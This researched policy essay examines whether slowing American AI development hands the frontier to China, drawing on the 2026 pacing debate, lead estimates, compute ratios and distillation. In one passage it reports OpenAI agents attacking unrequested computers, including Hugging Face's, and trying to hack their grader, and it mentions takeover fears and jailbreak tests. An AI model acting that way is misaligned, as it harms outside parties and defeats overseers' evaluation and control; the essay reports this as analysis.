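# Does Restricting AI Development at Home Hand the Frontier to Developers with Other Values?

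## The argument, its versions and its premises

Many politicians and AI executives argue that a country which restricts AI development at home will fall behind its rivals, and that the world's most capable AI systems will then carry a rival society's values. In the United States, that rival is nearly always China. American fears of losing such a race date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon took the argument to Congress. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors.

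In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies disagreed with the US government over this argument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities, but by no more than the American lead over China. President Donald Trump rejected any slowdown.

In this dispute, the frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A lead is the number of months since the leader reached the capability that the follower has now. A restriction is any rule or commitment that slows the development or release of AI in one country or company.

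### The September 2026 dispute

Amodei (2026) published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The computers they attacked included those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

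Amodei's remedy is pacing, which means running frontier development below its maximum speed without halting it. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so they can verify that it keeps its promises. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

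This was a change of mind for Amodei. At Davos in January 2026, he had said that slowing down was impossible because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang's Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026). By September he no longer treated those adversaries as a reason against any slowdown, only as a limit on it. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI who studies Chinese AI, quotes him as saying that if American companies slow by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei on why that would be so bad. He says Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies are working to prevent, and if they escaped those risks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

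Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way “because whoever wins AI wins”. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he allowed for guardrails without naming any, and that he blamed the warnings on “negative forces” who he said were raising things that would not happen. He went further in social network posts reproduced in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president and that his administration already had ample criminal and regulatory power over the companies.

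House Speaker Mike Johnson made the same argument on television, warning that “China will overlap us” (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). Two days later he told journalists that a moratorium would give up the country's edge and endanger national security, and that AI companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the companies to answer for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead of China. If China led, he said, “nothing else would matter” (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*).

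Amodei wrote that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead, so the two camps have more in common than the tone of the exchange suggests. They disagree about how serious the risks of AI itself are, and about whether the United States can safely give up any of its lead to reduce them.

### Kinds of restriction

How much a restriction reduces a country's lead depends on what it restricts. Developers train AI models with compute, the computing power of large numbers of specialised chips, and then they or their customers build the models into products. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the contest between countries into three levels: compute, models and applications. A rule can constrain one level without constraining the others.

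A halt stops the training of more capable models. American legislative proposals range from an outright ban on superintelligence to a compulsory "kill switch" for dangerous systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. Amodei told CBS that he might support the switch but opposes the ban, partly because it would forgo medical cures and partly because authoritarian countries would build the technology anyway. Pacing is milder than a halt. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, as comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not bolting a rocket engine to a car already doing 65 miles an hour.

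In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, take pacing to mean slowing the approach to fully automated AI development. A government could limit that automation directly or impose a compute cap, which is a ceiling on the computing power that a company may use for training or research.

In a release delay, the company builds at full speed but holds each finished model back from the public for longer, usually to test it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before. A country could therefore look slower, judged by the models people can use, without having slowed at the true frontier.

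Licensing requires a developer to get a government's permission before it trains or releases a model. Testing rules require it to run or undergo tests, and may also let the government act on the results. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed a scheme between the two. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control (an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop it) and automated research that could accelerate the others. The government could block a model that failed, which makes the scheme close to licensing, though Amodei would limit that power to the four risks.

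None of these rules applies to developers abroad. This matters most for open-weight models, which Chinese companies often publish and whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Governments try to slow foreign developers with export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, equipment or models to other countries.

### The five premises

Taken apart, the argument against restriction has five premises.

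1. A restriction slows the developers who must obey it. For a halt this is true by definition. For a testing rule it is a question of fact, and Astral Codex Ten argued in November 2025 that the effect of safety rules on the race was so small that even its direction was uncertain. If a rule turns out to cost its developers days or weeks, against a lead of months, the premise is false for that rule.

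2. Rivals do not slow down as well, or they gain what the restricted developers lose. Chinese companies learn a good deal from American ones, among other ways through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* draws the consequence that slower American companies would leave Chinese ones with less to distil and less to steal. If followers slow about as much as the leader, the first half of the premise fails. The second half concerns relocation, the movement of people, money or activity to another country, and evidence that little of this happens would refute it.

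3. The new leader's systems carry its society's values. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, contains a careful form of the claim: the political systems in which the most advanced AI arises will shape the rules and norms for developing and using it. A finding that Chinese and American models give much the same answers to moral and political questions, or that users can easily change a model's outlook, would count heavily against the stronger form, in which the models themselves hold the values. There is some reason to expect such a finding. Chinese and American companies do their initial training on largely the same, mostly Western, internet text, as Qian points out. But the worry would survive it in part, because a government can put an obedient system to its own uses whatever opinions the system expresses.

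4. Leading at the frontier decides whose values prevail. This fails if price, openness or speed of adoption determines which systems people and governments actually use. Anthropic itself concedes that having the most capable models is not sufficient. In the darker of the two futures it sketches for 2028, American models are still a few months ahead, and China nevertheless wins markets with cheaper systems and shifts the balance of power by adopting AI faster.

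5. The harm from losing the lead outweighs the safety that the restriction buys. Evidence that racing makes a catastrophe much more likely, whoever wins, would tip the scale the other way. So would evidence that a Chinese lead would do less harm than Americans fear. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, presses this second point: being authoritarian describes how a state treats its own people, and does not make it a threat to others. Anthropic's paper contains a partial reply, which is that China exports surveillance technology and so helps autocrats elsewhere to stifle dissent.

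The full argument requires all five premises to hold for the particular restriction under discussion. A person can therefore consistently accept the argument against a halt but reject it against a testing rule.

### Three versions of the argument

Trump and Johnson draw the strictest conclusion, that the government should not slow development at all. Trump thinks the feared catastrophes will not happen and that winning would itself help with the risks, so a restriction would add almost no safety and would not justify any loss of lead.

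Johnson's reasoning is harder to follow. A voluntary slowdown shortens the lead over China as much as a compulsory one of the same length, but he objects only to the compulsory one. His position is consistent if he expects companies to slow down very little by choice, or to speed up again when China gets close, which a statute might prevent. Otherwise he is arguing about who should decide, which has little to do with China.

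Amodei's version allows restrictions that delay American companies by no more than their lead over China. If both countries otherwise advance at the same rate and China does not respond to an American slowdown, each month of American delay in reaching a capability shortens the lead by a month. Assume a lead of six months, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven. If American companies work at half speed for a year, they make six months of progress while Chinese companies make twelve, and the two are level. The extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would use up 12 to 24 months of lead, more than the United States has.

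This explains why Amodei pairs the slowdown with measures to hold China back. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists these as restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights from theft. Amodei believes they could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Anthropic had set out the same programme in its *2028* paper in May, four months before the pacing essay. The company argued that China keeps up through illicit access to American compute and large-scale distillation of American models, and that stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Amodei later wished for a delay of the same length.

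Anthropic also argues that a long American lead lets companies and governments be more cautious. When rivals are close, it says, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate. It expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. On this view, a government that cares about safety should want a long lead. The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking a country to slow down and pull further ahead at the same time. The two aims are compatible only if the controls delay China by more months than pacing delays the United States.

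Critics also question Amodei's motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could bear the burden of the rules he wants, so pacing would protect Anthropic from newcomers. That is a good reason for other people to design the rules, but it doesn't settle whether China would take the lead.

The company version replaces the rival country with a rival laboratory. It holds that a careful laboratory that stops leaves the frontier to careless ones, which may be in the same city and fully share its society's values. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described a growing consensus among AI developers that progress might soon demand a slowdown, but that no single company could risk slowing down alone. By then, more than 1,200 employees of leading companies had signed a petition, “Pacing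 the Frontier”, which asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. In the prisoner's dilemma of the headline, every company would prefer that all slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that a company that finds its unreleased models frightening should slow down and “stop pretending you need anyone else's permission”, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. He is right about the dangers from a company's own models. But the company version of the argument is about the dangers from a competitor's models, which a company does nothing to reduce by stopping its own work.

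Anthropic's answer to the dilemma is what Amodei calls a race to the top, which means building carefully and succeeding commercially to push competitors to copy the careful practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company must race towards superintelligence to set this example, and that doing so draws others into the race. He adds that a company can also set a good example from second place.

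### Three meanings of “value-aligned”

All the versions depend on a contrast between AI that is aligned with the right values and AI that is not, but "aligned with the right values" can mean at least three things. It can mean that a system shares the political and moral outlook of the society where its developer works. It can mean that the system does what its developer intends, which is what engineers usually mean by alignment. Or it can mean that the developer follows careful safety practice by testing models, guarding against misuse and reporting what goes wrong.

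Whether an AI system does what its operators want is separate from whether those operators hold democratic values. OpenAI works in a democracy and presumably shares much of its outlook, but its agents did things in the Hugging Face incident that nobody at the company had asked for. By contrast, the facial recognition systems that Chinese security agencies have deployed in Xinjiang, which Anthropic cites as a model of automated repression, violate democratic values by doing what their operators want.

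Safety practice is a separate issue from values. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, found that R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing its safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic reports this result, and also that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. These findings are evidence of weaker safeguards and less disclosure, but not that the models carry the Communist Party's values, since Chinese officials have no more reason than American ones to want a chatbot that assists with crime.

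Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead combines different meanings of "other values". His claim that Chinese projects will run risks which American companies are “carefully preventing” is about systems that disobey their developers and developers who take too little care, while his warning about military domination is about systems that obey a government with the wrong aims. The comparison with American companies is weaker than it sounds, because he acknowledges in the same essay that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened across the American industry, including at Anthropic.

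Bauschard sees a deeper contradiction in Amodei's fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that the Chinese state will keep control of its AI. This is a little unfair, since Amodei treats China losing control of AI and China succeeding with it as separate dangers. But Bauschard is still right to ask why we should assume that the United States would control its own AI if AI becomes powerful enough to override every other source of national strength.

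### How large a lead is enough, and the view from China

Restriction within the lead requires deciding how large a lead a country needs to keep. During Qian's visit to Washington, several people said that stricter export controls would put the United States far enough ahead to be comfortable with pacing. Qian asked how far ahead that was, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes from American policy that the implicit answer is that a larger lead is always better. If so, the lead is never large enough for the country to slow down, and Amodei's version of the argument becomes Trump's in practice.

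Chinese models have consistently tested behind American ones over the past year, but people who oppose a slowdown keep finding other Chinese advantages to fear, such as talent, electricity, data, commercial use, the spread of open-weight models and adoption across the economy. Qian attributes this more to anxiety than to measurement, calls the collection the "but China" bundle, and argues that much of it has little bearing on the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but a shortage of advanced chips holds back its AI companies, and extra power cannot make up for that. As for talent, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

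Anthropic puts a number on the lead, 12 to 24 months, which Qian's acquaintances in Washington could not do. But this is the lead Anthropic wants to secure, and in its favourable scenario the lead keeps growing. Anthropic does not say when the lead would be large enough to give some of it up. Bauschard adds that an overwhelming American lead might be dangerous in itself, because Chinese leaders who saw their chance closing could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent.

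*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who say that both sides of the American dispute over slowing AI development want to contain China and preserve American technological dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thinks the rapid improvement of Chinese models frightened American companies, and says “they all want others to slow down while they keep running.” Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thinks Americans are in the habit of zero-sum thinking and expect other countries to do to them what they would do to others. China's Foreign Ministry was more restrained and criticised fear-mongering and “vicious competition” as obstacles to global governance of AI.

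A state newspaper has its own reasons to print this, and Ma's account of the companies' motives is a guess. But the experts have a point, because Amodei does say that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible. Anthropic also had not promised to slow down by itself. It committed unilaterally to admitting evaluators, while the limits on speed depend on other companies and governments. The last step of Amodei's plan needs Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing has little reason to cooperate with a slowdown that its own experts describe as containment.

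## How much a slowdown costs the leader, and whether followers slow too

Amodei would let American companies slow down by no more than their lead over China, which most measurements from 2026 put between four and nine months. How quickly a restriction would use up that lead depends on how much it slows American companies and whether Chinese companies slow down too.

### How far ahead the United States is

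A lead in months usually measures how long ago the leader had the follower's present abilities. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. A government considering a slowdown would want to know the forward-looking gap, but estimating it requires a forecast of the follower's chips, talent and methods, so nearly everyone reports the backward-looking gap. The two are equal only if the follower makes the same progress as fast as the leader did.

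Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a Capabilities Index. It then checks how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's score. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was close to that average in autumn 2026, when Epoch put GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

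The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compares open-weight models with closed ones. According to NDTV, it found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the institute estimated the gap at six to ten months, so by this measure Chinese developers have gained ground. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. This is consistent with Epoch's seven-month figure, which covers a different period and a different set of models.

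Government testers in the United States and Britain also examined Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that they found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest American models. In November 2026, the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The gap had widened partly because the firm had just changed its method. Tom's Hardware points out that Chinese models do worse on the new benchmarks, one of which tracks how often a model makes up facts.

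On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, the best American model had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese one 1,464. Heffernan gives the difference as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because Arena ratings have no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the same 56% for GPT-5 against GPT-5-mini, a cheaper version that does quite a bit worse on some other benchmarks. Two models can therefore be close in votes but far apart in ability. The same caution applies to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, which puts the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 within a few per cent of the American leaders.

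Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their strongest models internally for months beforehand, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead, which would make it nine. Comparing only open-weight models may instead overstate the lead, because it leaves out any stronger Chinese models whose weights are not public. Every measure also jumps when a new model appears, because each company releases one only every few weeks or months.

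In April 2025, the compute researcher Lennart Heim predicted in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, though he thought this would matter less than total compute. Chinese models did not catch up on Epoch's index that year. Newer forecasts concern when Chinese developers will match Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking skills raised national security concerns earlier in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated in August that Chinese organisations would be able to deploy an equally capable model widely by the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites another think tank's estimate of February 2027.

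### Why the compute ratio ranges from 5 to 1 to 16 to 1

Nearly everyone who studies the lead attributes it mainly to compute, but estimates of the American advantage in compute differ by a factor of three, mostly because researchers count different things. If a Chinese company rents American-made chips in Malaysia, researchers who count by location assign the chips to Malaysia, those who count by ownership assign them to the owner's country, and those who count by use assign them to China.

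The ratio of US to Chinese compute is at the low end when measured by where the chips are located. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by Just Security, puts the US share at 74%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data, finds that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

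The gap is much wider when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, nearly 14 times the Chinese share, not counting other American owners.

The 16 to 1 figure comes from IFP and compares the compute that each country's leading AI companies can use, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP's August report put the US national advantage in access at about 10 to 1, while *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) uses 9 to 1. According to IFP, the US and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China. The advantage in access is much smaller because China gets chips through sales that Washington has approved, smuggling, foundries in Taiwan and South Korea that may produce for Chinese front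 companies, and cloud rental.

Uncertainty about smuggling alone makes any precise ratio doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute, but the plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. China's total compute would be about 1.8 times as large at the top of that range as at the bottom.

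A national compute ratio is also a poor guide to the gap between any two companies. Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, and American chips are spread over several competing developers. Parrack estimates that one leading American company has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. National compute determines how much AI a country can run, but how good its best model can be depends more on the compute within a single project. Heim therefore expected a country with far fewer chips to keep producing a few competitive models.

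### The arithmetic of a slowdown

Let L be the lead in months, f the fraction of full speed at which the restricted leader works, and r the fraction at which the follower works. Suppose both countries progressed equally fast before the restriction. Each calendar month, the leader now makes f months of normal progress and the follower makes r months, so the lead shrinks by r − f months. If r is larger than f, the lead is gone after L/(r − f) months.

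If American companies have a seven-month lead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the Chinese companies catch up after 14 months. If the Chinese companies also slow by a quarter because they have less to copy, catching up takes 28 months. The table gives the number of months for other combinations.

| American speed | China at full speed | China at 75% | China at 50% |
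|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| 50% | 14 | 28 | never |
| 75% | 28 | never | never |

If the United States moved at half speed and China at full speed, a four-month lead would last eight months and a nine-month lead would last 18. China's speed therefore matters about as much as the whole disagreement over the size of the lead, but politicians usually discuss only the lead. David Sacks, for example, put it at six to nine months and concluded that “every month counts”, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. His conclusion follows only if China keeps its speed when the United States slows down.

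The formula simplifies by assuming constant speeds. If AI increasingly does the research itself, the leader's better models will help it widen its lead, and slowing down would also reduce that acceleration.

Chinese companies could also slow down for reasons of their own. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. The rules now burden companies with paperwork and testing, mostly about political content. But the 2023 delays were to releases, and research may have continued in the meantime. Copying is a stronger reason to expect China to slow down too.

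### How fast-following works

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. In post-training, developers teach it to solve problems, increasingly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a programming job, many times, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. Finding solutions by trial and error takes a lot of compute. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

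Distillation lets a follower skip much of this search. The follower opens accounts with an American developer, sometimes under false names or through resellers, and sends the model huge numbers of prompts in the areas where it wants to improve. It collects the answers, along with any visible reasoning and actions, and trains its own model to reproduce them. It can then do its own reinforcement learning from a much better starting point. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that the American company's chips generate the data, and that other Chinese developers can then distil from the first one's model.

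In DeepSeek's experiments, a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. How much a student model gains depends heavily on its size. Epoch AI compares several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. This is one reason IFP thinks chip controls also weaken distillation, because a developer without the compute for a large model cannot gain as much from a large teacher.

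These were DeepSeek's own models, and the distilled models did best on narrow tests. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation lets a company use several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Distilled models can also do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere.

Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* describes Anthropic's first detailed accusation, made in early 2026, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, which Epoch AI thinks may have yielded 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) of training data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1.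 In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and ChinaTalk attributes a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone.

These counts come from Anthropic, which wants Congress to outlaw the practice, and several Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on it. The counts also measure how much data the companies took, not how much their models improved. War on the Rocks says isolating distillation's share of China's progress is complex. There is some independent support, though. Hindustan Times notes that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

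Distillation is only one of the ways a company gains by staying close behind the leader. ChinaTalk calls them all "drafting", a term from cycling. American companies pay a premium for new datasets and for the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, and suppliers sell the same material far more cheaply some months later. Followers also learn which ideas are worth trying through publications, conversations and the researchers they hire. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model, several companies released their own. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth of the compute used for o1, although its figure for o1 is a guess.

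Epoch nevertheless doubts that borrowed ideas give followers much of an advantage. American companies read Chinese papers too, and a company that learns of a new method still has to run experiments and then spend perhaps three months on training, while the leader keeps advancing. A follower that stole a model's weights, by contrast, would have the finished system at once. IFP believes that well-resourced state hackers can already steal weights and that AI companies can't stop them.

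### From chips to months

IFP used these considerations to estimate the US lead, as ChinaTalk describes. Based on how AI capabilities have risen with compute, a 16-to-1 compute advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about half that. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments, IFP estimates that distillation lets followers make up the other 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that fast-following saves them somewhat more time, because distillation is only part of it.

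The estimate also implies how much of its lead the United States would lose by restricting compute. A sixteenfold compute advantage is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each one adds 13/4, or about 3.25 months. Halving the compute of American AI companies would undo one doubling and cut the lead before distillation from 13 months to about 9.75. If distillation still closed half of the remaining lead, the measured lead would fall from 6.5 months to about 4.9. If distillation always closed 6.5 months, the measured lead would fall to about 3.25. The United States would still be ahead in either case.

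This calculation depends on capability rising by the same amount with each doubling of compute, at every level of compute, on the cut falling evenly on training and experiments, and on China's compute not growing any faster in response. The value of a doubling is also uncertain. IFP's August report put the advantage in access to compute at 10 to 1, the lead at about eight months and the contribution of distillation at about seven months. Those figures imply that 3.3 doublings are worth about 15 months, so halving compute would set the leader back about 4.5 months.

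The design of the cap matters even more. If the rule limits American companies to half the compute they would otherwise use, and that limit keeps growing at the old rate, they lose the 3.25 months once. Under a fixed ceiling, they lose another 3.25 months each time China's compute doubles, because their own stays flat.

IFP's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much China would slow down. Suppose again that American companies work at half speed. If Chinese companies continued at full speed, they would close their present seven-month gap in 14 months. But distillation alone cannot take a company past the model it copies, so Chinese companies would need their own research to overtake. IFP estimates that they would be 13 months behind if they had no American models to distil. Starting from there, they would need 26 months to catch up, about as long as if they started seven months behind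 and worked at 77% of full speed. The actual time would probably be between 14 and 26 months, because Chinese companies would keep what they had already learned.

### Caps, delays and safety tests

ChinaTalk applied this reasoning in December 2026 to two policies. The first is pacing, through a compute cap or limits on automated research. ChinaTalk concludes that pacing would lose the United States a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it. Each step forward in AI takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so a company that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than the share suggests. China also has too few chips to take full advantage.

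The second policy is a release delay. If fast-following is worth about six months to Chinese companies, and American companies delayed releasing their models by six months, their Chinese competitors would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same and thinks it might even widen.

A six-month delay in American releases would at first make a seven-month lead look like one month, because the usual measures compare public releases. American companies would be as far ahead as before, but voters and politicians could easily conclude that the policy had failed. The argument also requires companies to keep the unreleased models secret. If Chinese hackers stole the weights, the delay would hold back the public and American customers but not China.

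A release delay shortens the lead only a little, partly because it restricts less than a compute cap does. It doesn't slow the automated research that worries Amodei most. A compute cap limits that research, but it also shortens the lead more.

Testing and disclosure rules cost far less than either. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lists the main requirements in such rules and calls them "relatively cheap asks". The largest companies must publish a safety policy and a description of how their models should behave. They may not punish whistleblowers. They must check whether their models can hack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government if so.

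IFP's figures support that judgement. If safety tests took 1% of an American company's compute, the company would lose about 0.05 months, or a day and a half. At 5%, it would lose about a week. Tests can also delay a release by weeks, but research continues in the meantime. The premise that a restriction gives away the lead is therefore close to false for rules of this kind.

### The case that the United States can afford pacing

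Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, defends pacing on grounds of American national security. Parrack argues that the United States' research lead of a few months matters less than its compute advantage of several years. Even after giving up some of the research lead, the United States would have about nine times as many chips as China.

More chips speed up research, but less than proportionally, because researchers cannot divide every problem into parallel parts. Parrack estimates that an American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, roughly the square root of 3.5. The American company could match its competitor's research with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customer services. If it found itself falling behind, it could move chips back to research.

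Chips also determine how many AI workers a country can use, in the economy or the armed forces. If China spent half of its compute on research and one American company matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for running AI. If four American companies each matched it, the ratio would fall to 14, still a large advantage. Parrack's reasoning addresses the fear of military inferiority better than the fear of losing the frontier, since a country can run nine times as many AI systems as its rival and still not have the best one.

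Parrack also questions whether pacing would cause much delay. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of this. But OpenAI is one company, and its competitors did not all stop when it did, so it is harder to establish how much time the country as a whole would save. A slower pace would also give companies time to protect their model weights. Without that protection, China could take the lead overnight by stealing them.

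Parrack considers three objections separately: China might pool its compute while the United States could not, export controls might fail during the slowdown, and the United States might lose its lead by accident. The last deserves more attention than it usually gets, because measures of the lead disagree by several months and provide little information about unreleased Chinese models. A government that planned to slow down until it had only one month of lead left could pass that point without noticing.

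If American companies already did research almost twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should be growing, but Epoch's figures show that it has stayed near seven months. Fast-following could explain this, since Chinese companies may be copying what they cannot discover quickly enough themselves. Parrack expects the American research advantage to grow as AI takes over more of the research, so past figures may understate it.

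### What could keep China at full speed

The quality of China's own research is the most direct evidence against the view that it depends on the leader. DeepSeek developed a memory-saving design called multi-head latent attention and a method of reinforcement learning called GRPO that needs less computing power. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes Chinese laboratories as world leaders in making models more efficient. A shortage of chips may even help, because it gives companies more reason to try risky methods that might need far fewer of them.

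Epoch AI is sceptical that this could close a tenfold gap in compute. Testing new ideas takes large experiments, and companies with plenty of compute can run more of them. The Transformer, the design underlying today's language models, came from Google, and reasoning models came from OpenAI. When DeepSeek publishes a way to save compute, American companies can use it too, so the gap stays about as wide.

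Dependence on distillation also varies between Chinese companies. The newsletter Interconnected argued that large technology companies need it much less than start-ups do because they have enough data of their own, and noted that Anthropic had not caught any of them distilling its models. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign of all, which weakens the argument. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a better example of a large company that does without distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling any outside company's models. American media reported that Zhang wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. According to AI Under Heaven, the Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, which was that distillation can bring a company closer to Claude but makes it hard to surpass Claude.

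If other companies follow ByteDance, Chinese AI may advance more slowly for a while but then depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow it less. But most of the evidence of large-scale distillation so far dates from 2026, the same year as the ban.

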